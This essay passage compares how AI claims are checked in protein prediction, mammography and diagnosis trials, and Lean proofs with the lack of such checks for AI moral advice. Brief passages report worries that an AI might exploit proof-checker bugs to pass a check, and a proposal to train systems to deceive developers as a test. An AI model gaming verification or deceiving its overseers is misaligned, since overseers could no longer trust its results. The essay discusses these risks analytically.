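In both cases AlphaFold's reputation was a reason to look again, and the data settled the matter because both sides accepted the NMR measurements while disagreeing about the structure. In the promise case, the ethicists and the program could also go back over everything that happened that Saturday, but they already agree about those events, so reviewing them wouldn't settle the disagreement.

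A team led by the crystallographer Thomas Terwilliger compared AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray data and found substantial errors in about a tenth of the parts predicted with the highest confidence.

### Grading confidence

Those ratings are also predictions. AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a number from 0 to 100, an estimate of the residue's score on a measure called lDDT. The real score is based on the distances from the residue's atoms to nearby atoms in the measured structure. It is the average of the shares of those distances that the predicted structure reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms.

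Once the measured structure is available, anyone can compare the estimated score with the real one. If a thousand residues have estimates of about 90 and their real scores average 70, the program is overconfident. When DeepMind made this comparison on more than 10,000 protein chains, the correlation was 0.76. CASP's organisers now describe groups' estimates for their own models as "consistently reliable". Reliable estimates help a biologist who can't check a prediction decide which parts to trust. A moral adviser could also attach "90 percent sure" to each verdict, but nobody could later count how many of those verdicts were right.

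Programs are worse at choosing between their own attempts. The CASP16 assessment of single proteins calls this a persistent weakness across most groups. Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues (2026), in *Highlights of model quality assessment in CASP16*, describe a harder version of the task, where entrants had to pick the five best models of a protein complex from thousands. Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, asked general-purpose coding agents to predict structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to protein databases and much worse without them, and their choices among their own attempts were also poor, barely better than chance.

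These findings are compatible. A weather forecaster might know that forecasts are less reliable in spring without knowing which of five forecasts for next Tuesday is best.

### Designs that failed in the laboratory

Designing a protein that does a job is a different task from predicting a protein's shape. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published tests of proteins designed by its general-purpose GPT-6 models. GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins to attach to chosen human proteins, and OpenAI's partner Onava made them and measured whether they attached. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding across all five targets in the main test.

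Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) showed evidence of binding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, gives the count for each target: 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. More than half of the successes therefore came from a single target. Ifeng's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares the overall rate with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The comparison is rough because the two tests used partly different targets.

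GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, a specialised program supplied the amino-acid sequences, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, screened the candidates before Onava made any of them. All 322 designs passed the screening, but 287 of them, about nine in ten, showed no sign of binding in the laboratory. Without the laboratory tests, OpenAI could have reported 322 designs that had passed screening by two respected programs. People sometimes propose using one AI system to grade another's moral judgment, which would be a check like the screening but with no laboratory test afterwards.

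Other tasks went better. When GPT-6 models wrote new sequences for known structures, 85 percent of the designs for one target and 62 percent for another bound to their targets. But on the original problem of predicting a whole structure from its sequence alone, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. OpenAI cautions that memorisation may have raised some of its scores on computer benchmarks, since the structures were already public. CASP avoids this problem by using unpublished structures.

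The laboratory result is limited because a design can fail if it is hard to manufacture, and one that binds may do nothing useful. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no figures on the designs' binding strength, potency or toxicity. OpenAI next plans to test whether the proteins that bind do anything useful.

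## Diagnosis, where outcomes come late and some answers rest on expert panels

A radiologist who sees nothing wrong on a woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) may wait two years to learn whether she had a tumour. For some other conditions, nobody ever learns for certain whether the diagnosis was right. Medical researchers have still compared AI systems with doctors. Some of their checks are nearly as reliable as CASP's, while others consist only of asking a panel of experts.

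In medicine, a *reference standard* is the test, later outcome or panel verdict that researchers treat as the correct diagnosis when they measure accuracy. They then usually report two figures:

sensitivity = sick people the test catches / all sick people

specificity = healthy people the test clears / all healthy people

A radiologist can easily maximise either sensitivity or specificity at the expense of the other. One who calls every woman back for more tests has a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of zero.

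Both figures depend on knowing who is sick. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, note that most conditions have no single error-free test. The main options, roughly from strongest to weakest, are:

1. *A tissue test.* A pathologist examines a sample from the patient under a microscope.
2. *Later events.* Researchers wait to see whether the disease shows itself.
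3. *A fixed rule for combining imperfect tests.* For an infection, the rule might combine a laboratory culture with a genetic test.
4. *A panel that knows what happened next.* Experts read the patient's whole record, including later visits, and agree on a diagnosis.
5. *A panel that doesn't.* Experts agree on a diagnosis from what doctors knew at the time.

The order isn't strict. Pathologists sometimes disagree about what they see, and a slow disease may not appear before a study ends.

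### A hundred thousand mammograms

The MASAI trial in Sweden used the two strongest standards. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read each mammogram in the highest risk category, and one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system marked suspicious spots on the riskier images.

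The trial therefore compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it, and didn't test AI on its own. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the system flagged 655 women as extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 39 percent. Sixteen radiologists took part, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

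Pathology reports showed whether a woman who was called back had cancer. Pathologists had no tissue from the women whom the radiologists had cleared, so the reports could reveal false alarms but not missed tumours. To find missed tumours, the researchers had to wait for *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one. An interval cancer provides delayed feedback on the decision to send a woman home. It is an imperfect sign of a mistake, since some of these tumours grow quickly and may not have been visible at the screening.

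Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues published the two-year results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*Lancet*, January 2026). The table combines them with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues and the interval cancer numbers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
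|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, screening found 338 of the 420 cancers eventually diagnosed, a sensitivity of 80.5 percent. The radiologists also did 44 percent fewer readings.

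Eleven fewer women had interval cancers in the AI group, or about one fewer for every 4,700 women screened. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 41 percent of the time. Lund University's report of "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" is correct as a count, but the trial did not establish that AI causes a reduction.

MASAI was designed as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers choose beforehand. The margin was 20 percent. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are reasonably compatible with about 61 to 110 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with 93 in the control group. At the top of that range, the AI group's rate would be 18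 percent higher than the control group's, just inside the margin, so the researchers could conclude that the AI-supported method was not unacceptably worse. The evidence that the method finds more cancers at screening is much stronger.

The radiologists may also have improved during the trial. Among the first 80,000 women, AI-supported screening found 20 percent more cancers than the standard method, and over the whole trial it found 29 percent more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the system, perhaps because they kept seeing follow-up tests confirm its warnings.

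### Cancers that would never have mattered

Finding more cancers isn't always good. *Overdiagnosis* means finding a disease that would never have harmed the patient if nobody had looked for it. The pathologist correctly reports cancer, and the woman counts as a success in the study even though she had an operation she didn't need.

Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity. If the radiologists in MASAI's control group had found another 50 harmless tumours, their sensitivity would have risen from 73.8 to 77 percent, even though they would have missed the same number of dangerous cancers.

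The trial's two randomly assigned groups were nearly the same size and should have contained about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain part of the difference. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some may have been harmless.

Hernström and colleagues examined the types of extra cancer detected in the AI group. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Reassuringly, there was no increase in the lowest grade of the main in situ type, a common source of overdiagnosis, and about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which tends to grow most slowly.

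Nobody can say which women were overdiagnosed, because treatment removes the evidence of what the tumour would have done. Researchers can still compare whole groups. If the extra detections were useful, women screened with AI should later have fewer advanced cancers and fewer deaths than women screened without it. Two years is too short to show this. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez noted that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes and covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

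### Who marked the emergency cases

Reading mammograms is a fairly narrow task. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose model on a broader one, diagnosing patients from written information. They compared OpenAI's o1 series, which newer models have since replaced, with physicians in several experiments.

The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency department patients at a Boston hospital. For each of three points in a patient's record, the o1 model and two experienced physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses based on what staff had recorded by then. A list succeeded if it contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

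| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, when a nurse judges urgency | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

By admission, o1's lead over the better physician was down to two patients, 62 against 60.

According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), two of its authors, the physicians Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, decided what the correct diagnoses were. Each read every patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis, and then they met to settle their disagreements. Software put all the diagnosis lists into the same format, and Kanjee and Rodman graded them from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether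 a list came from a person or a machine, one answered "can't tell" 84 percent of the time and the other 94 percent.

So the standard was a panel of two physicians who knew how the cases had turned out. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model correctly suggested that the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, had led to inflammation of the heart. A grader who has seen the later tests can recognize the right diagnosis even if they wouldn't have thought of lupus at the time, so ordinary physicians can grade a machine that may be better at diagnosis than they are.

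One weakness of this method is that a record contains only the tests somebody ordered. If o1 had correctly named a rare disease that nobody at the hospital considered, and the patient had recovered anyway, Kanjee and Rodman would probably have marked the diagnosis wrong. Deciding whether a diagnosis is "very close" also takes judgment, and the two graders gave the same score only 54 percent of the time before discussing their differences.

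In the other experiments, both the scoring standard and the size of the model's lead varied. The lead was largest on five cases about what to do next for a patient, which were scored using guides that 25 experts had helped develop. A preview version of o1 had a median score of 89 percent, while physicians using ordinary resources had scored 34 percent in an earlier study. On six diagnostic cases that researchers had kept unpublished for decades, the model's median was 97 percent and the physicians' was 74 percent, but the difference could have been due to chance. The model also did not clearly beat physicians at naming the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

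The questions about what to do next are the most like moral questions, and their answers depend most on expert agreement. The model gave the answers the experts wanted far more often than practising physicians did, but this doesn't show that patients would have done better. Brodeur and colleagues call for trials with real patients, and the title of the published version of their paper no longer includes "superhuman".

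### A system that doctors liked

Doctors who use a good system don't necessarily make better diagnoses. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (September 2026) reported on a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that the European Union has cleared for medical use. Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three cases of rheumatic disease. Half could use the system, and the others worked as usual. The correct answers came from published case reports.

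Physicians with the system averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others. But their first choice of diagnosis was correct 33.3 percent of the time, compared with 35.0 percent for the other group. They did somewhat better when any of their three suggestions counted (49.2 against 39.2 percent), though the difference could easily be chance. Working alone, the system was also right 33.3 percent of the time. There were only three cases, so one disease that the system handles unusually well or badly could change these figures a lot. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

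About two-thirds of the physicians called the system trustworthy, and more than 80 percent said they would use it again. Their average confidence in their diagnoses rose from 39 to 57 percent after they consulted it. Their accuracy also rose, from 22 to 33 percent, but the comparison group did just as well without the system. A study without that group might have credited the system with the improvement. If nobody had known the correct diagnoses, the researchers could have seen that the doctors using the system were faster, more confident and happy with it, but not whether it made them more accurate.

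Other trials have had better results. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a version of GPT-4 that they had set up to compare its reasoning with the physician's and point out disagreements. Physicians scored 75 percent with ordinary resources, 82 percent when they consulted the system after giving their own answer and 85 percent when they consulted it first. Two physicians graded the answers using expert-written guides, without knowing which group each answer came from. An analysis of 15 studies, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, found a small average benefit of a fifth of a standard deviation. The rheumatology result is not typical, but it shows that approval and confidence can't replace checking the answers.

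### When the panel is the standard

Some conditions have no definitive test. Five conditions account for more than 95 percent of vertigo diagnoses in general practice, and according to the study protocol *Prospective diagnostic accuracy study of history taking and physical examination*, none of them has a generally accepted reference standard. The protocol calls for a *panel diagnosis*, in which several experts review everything known about a patient and agree on an answer.

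Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 studies that used expert panels to make diagnoses. Thirty were about psychiatric disorders, half of those about dementia, and 17 were about heart and circulatory disease. Among studies that reported panel size, the most common size was two. Sixty-seven studies left out details that another team would need to repeat the procedure, and only ten compared the panel's diagnoses with some other standard.

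An expert panel can take precautions against bias. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, researchers compared a new blood test with three physicians' judgments of what kind of infection each patient had. Each physician labelled the patients without seeing the others' labels, so one forceful doctor couldn't sway the rest, and the researchers accepted any label that at least two of them chose. The researchers also hid the new test's results from the panel. Otherwise the physicians might have relied on the test, and their agreement with it would have counted as evidence of its accuracy. This problem is called *incorporation bias*, and a panel of ethicists that read a machine's argument before giving its own verdict would be open to it too.

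Hiding the test results from the panel doesn't help if the panel and the test share the same assumptions. *Nociplastic* pain seems to come from changes in how the nervous system processes signals, without clear damage to tissue or nerves. Researchers compared a set of criteria for it with experts' classifications. In *Reply to Schouten et al* (2026), they conceded that both drew on the same ideas about the condition, which may have inflated the agreement.

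*Addressing the need for economic modelling* (2026) points out that a test can give a patient the correct diagnosis and still be marked wrong if the reference standard is mistaken. If the standard is an expert panel that is right about 90 patients out of 100, a machine that is right about all 100 will score 90 percent, and a machine that copies the panel, mistakes included, will score 100. A hospital that went by these scores would buy the less accurate machine. Researchers can use a panel to show that a machine matches its verdicts better than individual doctors do, but they can't use it to show that the machine is better than the panel.

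In medicine, later outcomes can often settle a disagreement between experts and a machine. Suppose a panel attributes 40 patients' memory loss to depression, but a machine classifies them as having Alzheimer's disease. Researchers can follow the patients for five years, see whose memory keeps getting worse, and ask pathologists to examine the brains of those who die. If the machine was right about 30 of the 40, the panel has good reason to concede, because the panel's diagnoses implied that most of these patients would not develop dementia. It can concede without first accepting the machine's reasoning. The ethicists who advised the woman to keep her promise made no prediction that could fail in this way.

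Medicine doesn't always have this advantage. Experts' agreement partly determines what counts as nociplastic pain, so if a machine drew the boundary differently, the result might be a new definition rather than a mistake. Researchers could find out which patients respond to which treatments, and the experts might change the definition as a result, but they would still have to decide which differences between patients matter.

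Even the MASAI researchers had to choose a non-inferiority margin, and no later outcome could show whether they chose the right one. Their margin of 20 percent meant that they would call AI-supported screening non-inferior if they could rule out more than about 19 extra interval cancers among 53,000 women. Someone who would accept a margin of at most 10 percent, even to save radiologists nearly half of their readings, would have to call the same result inconclusive. That person could still agree with the researchers about every diagnosis in the trial.

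## Mathematics, where a computer can check the proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The problem had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and reading it nonstop at one line per second would take more than six months. The day after its release, the volunteers behind the proof checker Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified that it was correct, without running an experiment, waiting for an outcome or having time to read it.

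The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have the form x + yi, where i is the square root of −1 and x is the *real part*. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

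Computers had already located more than ten trillion of these zeros, all with a real part of 1/2, but mathematicians don't treat this as proof. The Mertens conjecture, a related claim about whole numbers, holds for every number anyone has tried, yet mathematicians proved it false in 1985.

### What Lean verifies

A published proof leaves out steps that an expert reader can fill in. A *formal* proof includes all of them, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In Lean it has these parts:

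1. Definitions fix the meaning of each term, using simpler terms that Lean already has.
2. A statement expresses the theorem in those terms.
3. A person or an AI system supplies the steps of the proof, and may cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib.
4. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows, by a permitted rule, from axioms, definitions or results that it has already checked. If one step fails, it rejects the proof.

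A proof assistant's kernel can check a proof without mathematical insight, and nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. The check is independent in the same way as looking outside to see whether a weather app was right.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports compiling all 175,187 files without errors on computers at the University of Waterloo. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) at MIT reports that this second kernel took less than 28 minutes.

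A kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner had never seen one try without being asked to. Breitner had just written con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false result, provided set theory is sound. It accepted the Riemann proof too.

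Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. On 22 November, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 technical claims that it did not prove. Three days later, Anthropic staff posted a version of the formal proof that was about 76,000 lines long and also passed every check.

### What people still judge

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line version that looks right and Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

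Nobody could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, because it can be proved and people may believe that the proof establishes more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in about 38 of those 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

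The Riemann hypothesis was in a better position. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before anyone had a proof. In Mathlib's version, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib therefore assigns one, and the statement excludes that point. Someone has to notice details like this and decide that they are harmless. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement carefully. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement.

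People also have to accept the axioms. The proof uses Lean's three standard ones. One treats two statements that imply each other as equal, and another does something similar for things that a definition groups together. The third is a form of the *axiom of choice*, which lets a proof pick a member from any collection that isn't empty, without saying how. It implies that a solid ball can in principle be divided into five pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. This is possible because the pieces are too irregular to have well-defined volumes. Some mathematicians have rejected the axiom because of results like this.

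People who doubt the axiom of choice needn't worry about its use in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers, and a result of Kurt Gödel's implies that any such statement with a proof that uses the axiom also has a proof without it. More broadly, Hales reassures readers that mathematicians can translate Lean's foundations into standard set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. But Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. People still have to accept a few principles that no checker has verified, and nearly all mathematicians accept these.

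### Singer's argument in a proof checker

Moral arguments can have the same form. In the 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief than they do. A version with one donor goes like this:

1. A death from famine is bad.
2. For any act and any event: if the event is bad, the act would prevent it, and the act would not sacrifice anything of comparable moral importance, then one ought to do the act.
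3. Giving this money would prevent a death from famine, and would not sacrifice anything of comparable moral importance.
4. Therefore, one ought to give this money.

The proof applies line 2 with "giving this money" as the act and "a death from famine" as the event. By lines 1 and 3, all three conditions hold, so the conclusion in line 4 follows. Lean could check this in a fraction of a second. It would also accept the proof if someone replaced "ought to" with "must never" throughout, because the kernel's check doesn't depend on what "ought" means.

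Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis, it lists the three standard ones. If someone entered Singer's premises as axioms, the command would list them, and readers would know exactly what they had to accept.

The result has some value, because anyone who thinks the donor has no duty to give must reject at least one premise. Hardly anyone rejects the first. The third is partly factual, and researchers can measure how many deaths a charity prevents. It also raises the moral question of whether the donor's holiday is of comparable importance to a life, which most people don't find hard to answer. People mainly dispute the second premise.

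Singer supports the premise with a case in which you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. You ought to wade in, even though you will ruin your clothes. Critics reply that the pond contains one child, whereas the premise applies again after every donation, until giving more would mean sacrificing something comparable to what it prevents. Singer accepts that consequence, but also offers a weaker premise, on which people need only give up things that have no moral significance. The argument would pass Lean's check with either premise. Choosing between them means weighing the pond case against the burden of repeated giving, and people weigh these differently.

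The translation can go wrong too. At the pond, "prevent" means that this child would have died and now won't. A donation to a large charity might only lower the expected number of deaths. If the second premise is convincing for one kind of prevention and the third is true only of the other, the argument fails, but the computer still accepts the formal version because it uses the same symbol for both. A mathematician can expose the similar mistake about Fermat's Last Theorem by putting in zeros, but people who disagree about whether Singer's principle should cover small reductions in risk don't have a counterexample that both sides must accept.

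### Questions the axioms leave open

Some mathematical disputes also come down to which premises to accept. The *continuum hypothesis* is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers (all the points on a line). Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory can't refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent. Jesse Han and Floris van Doorn later verified in Lean that the axioms leave the question open.

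A mathematician could add an axiom that settles the continuum hypothesis, but would then have to defend the axiom. The set theorist Hugh Woodin argued around 2001 that the hypothesis is false, and later came to favour an axiom on which it is true. With a better theorem prover, Woodin could have learned more about what each axiom implies, but he would still have had to decide which to adopt.

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argues in the 2020 book *Morality and Mathematics* that proof gives mathematics less of an advantage over ethics than people suppose. A proof establishes that a theorem follows from some axioms. Philosophers can likewise show that a moral conclusion follows from some moral principles, and mathematicians disagree about axioms just as philosophers disagree about principles.

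That seems right in principle, but the difference in practice is large. Nearly every working mathematician accepts axioms strong enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Singer and Korsgaard could probably agree on a list of moral principles, but the list would have to be too vague to settle whether the woman should have kept her promise.

Clarke-Doane sees another difference between the two subjects. Euclid assumed that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point not on it. Other geometries drop this assumption, and nobody in pure mathematics now asks which geometry is true, because each correctly describes its own kind of space. A *pluralist* about sets similarly holds that the continuum hypothesis is true of some universes of sets and false of others, and that mathematicians can study both.

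If ethics is like this, the donor "ought" to give the money in the sense fixed by Singer's principle but not in the sense fixed by a more lenient one, and both claims are true. The donor still has to decide whether to give it. Clarke-Doane argues that pluralism can remove a question about what is true while leaving the question of what to do unanswered. People who ask for moral advice usually want to know what to do.

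### A good record in other fields

If nobody can check the premises, perhaps people could trust a reasoner that has proved reliable elsewhere. Sinhababu proposed something like this for the psychological processes that produce beliefs. The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a version for machines, which the blogger Bentham’s Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, calls arguably the most promising plan for getting AI to do philosophical reasoning. It works roughly as follows:

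1. Developers train several highly capable systems to follow different rules of reasoning. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, for example, and another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less well.
2. They score the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They keep the systems that do best and ask them the questions that nobody can check, perhaps combining their answers.

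Shulman described the idea in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and added some safeguards. He said the set of rules should be small and simple, because a huge one could list the answers its designers wanted. One possible rule is to ask whether you would reason the same way if the political sides were swapped. Developers should also train a system to deceive them while following the rules, and check whether the rules expose the deception. For difficult questions, they could test whether a system given only the data available in 1900 can predict quantum mechanics. Shulman admits that such big questions are scarce, and that learning the answer to one can give away the answers to others.

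The plan has an advantage over asking a panel, since nobody's moral opinions affect the scores. But like Sinhababu's method, it works only if success carries over to ethics, and nobody has moral scores to test that. Success doesn't always carry over even between checkable fields. For example, OpenAI's general-purpose models did far worse than a specialised program at predicting protein structures.

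Bentham's Bulldog objects more specifically that good reasoning may make a system's beliefs consistent without making them true, if it starts from the wrong intuitions. Two systems, A and B, could follow the same rules and give identical answers to every question in mathematics, physics and forecasting, while only A starts with a strong intuition that promises bind people even when breaking them would do somewhat more good. Their scores would be equal, so the contest would keep both or discard both. If the woman asked about her Saturday, A would advise her to help her friend and B would advise her to stay with her brother, though neither had made a mistake in reasoning.

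Bentham's Bulldog replies that training which makes a system extremely capable might also improve its starting intuitions. People often ignore the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't. This is a fair point about some errors. A system that confuses a thousand deaths with a million will forecast epidemics badly, so the contest would tend to remove it. But a system can count deaths correctly and still hold that a million deaths are less than a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths. Some philosophers hold this kind of view, and forecasting scores can't show whether the view is wrong.

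The second reply is that no other method gets closer, so if this one fails, it is hard to see what could give people assurance. A commenter on Forethought's site answered that people could at least adjust for known differences between checkable and uncheckable fields. Someone, apparently Bentham's Bulldog, suggested adding test questions from uncheckable fields where people are already confident of the answer. The commenter thought this was an improvement but asked how people would decide which answers to mark as right. For ethics, the extra questions would test agreement with existing moral opinion. In 1700, for example, most people with the authority to set such a test would have marked a system wrong for condemning slavery.

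Humans may be evidence that the transfer works. Bentham's Bulldog argues that evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, but gave them a general ability to reason that also lets people know things they can't verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they recede beyond the observable universe. Another reader objected that people know about those stars from physics, which has passed many tests and implies that nothing special happens at the edge of what we can see. This reader thinks ethics also advances through experience. The physics example shows how a checked theory can support an unchecked claim, because the same laws cover both, but nobody has shown that the rules that predict eclipses or election results imply anything about promises.

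The contest could still remove many systems that reason badly about everything. Bentham's Bulldog is fairly cautious about what AI could achieve beyond that, giving perhaps a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

### Whether philosophy will lag behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, worries that progress in philosophy will fall behind progress in science and technology. In its summary of a June 2026 interview with Wei Dai, Forethought asks whether AI systems' wisdom will inevitably "lag dangerously behind" their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Wei Dai has argued that people understand science much better than they understand how philosophy works, so it would be suspicious if the same methods happened to suit both. Cryptographers, for instance, tend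 to be highly intelligent and careful, but in Wei Dai's experience few of them are good philosophers.

Developers can also train a system on millions of proofs and have a program check each one, which they can't do for answers to moral questions about promises. The mathematics of 2026 fits Wei Dai's worry. AI systems produced famous results that others could certify within days, but nobody has certified a comparable result in ethics, perhaps partly because there is no way to certify one.

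Clay and Ontiveros are more hopeful. They argue in the journal *Metaphilosophy* that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did, and that progress will probably speed up significantly. Even if both predictions come true and philosophy moves faster than it ever has, it could still fall further behind mathematics.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith describes extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases as a central task of philosophy. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, gives manipulation as an example. People agree that brainwashing is manipulative, but are much less sure about emotional rhetoric. An AI system that can predict exactly how a person will react to each phrasing faces choices that no human adviser has faced. It can't always settle what would count as manipulation by asking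 the person, because the answer may depend on how it words the question.

Carlsmith distinguishes being *capable* of the philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection from being *disposed* to do it. Carlsmith thinks sufficiently advanced systems will probably have the capability by default, so the disposition is the bigger concern. This complicates Shulman's plan, because a contest on checkable questions could select a system that understands human ethics very well but extends it in ways humans would not endorse on reflection.

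Carlsmith also doubts that there is one objectively correct way to do ethics. Intelligent aliens would probably develop similar methods for predicting whether a new technology is safe, since bad methods lead to bad predictions. But they might extend their moral concepts quite differently from humans without making any mistake. If so, success in physics would favour rules of reasoning that humans and aliens share, and couldn't identify those particular to humans. Carlsmith thinks skills such as logic and well-calibrated forecasting can help with philosophy, and suggests that philosophers may borrow habits, such as preferring simple theories, from fields with clearer answers. But in ethics, Carlsmith writes, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind".

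### How far moral training carries over

Developers can run a more modest test of whether moral training in one setting changes behaviour in another. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported, in *Teaching Claude Why*, that it sometimes does. They trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did stories in which AI systems behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits.

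A developer who looked only at the test in the last result would have concluded that direct training worked. Testing the models in different situations showed how little they had learned. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic about alignment training in general. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

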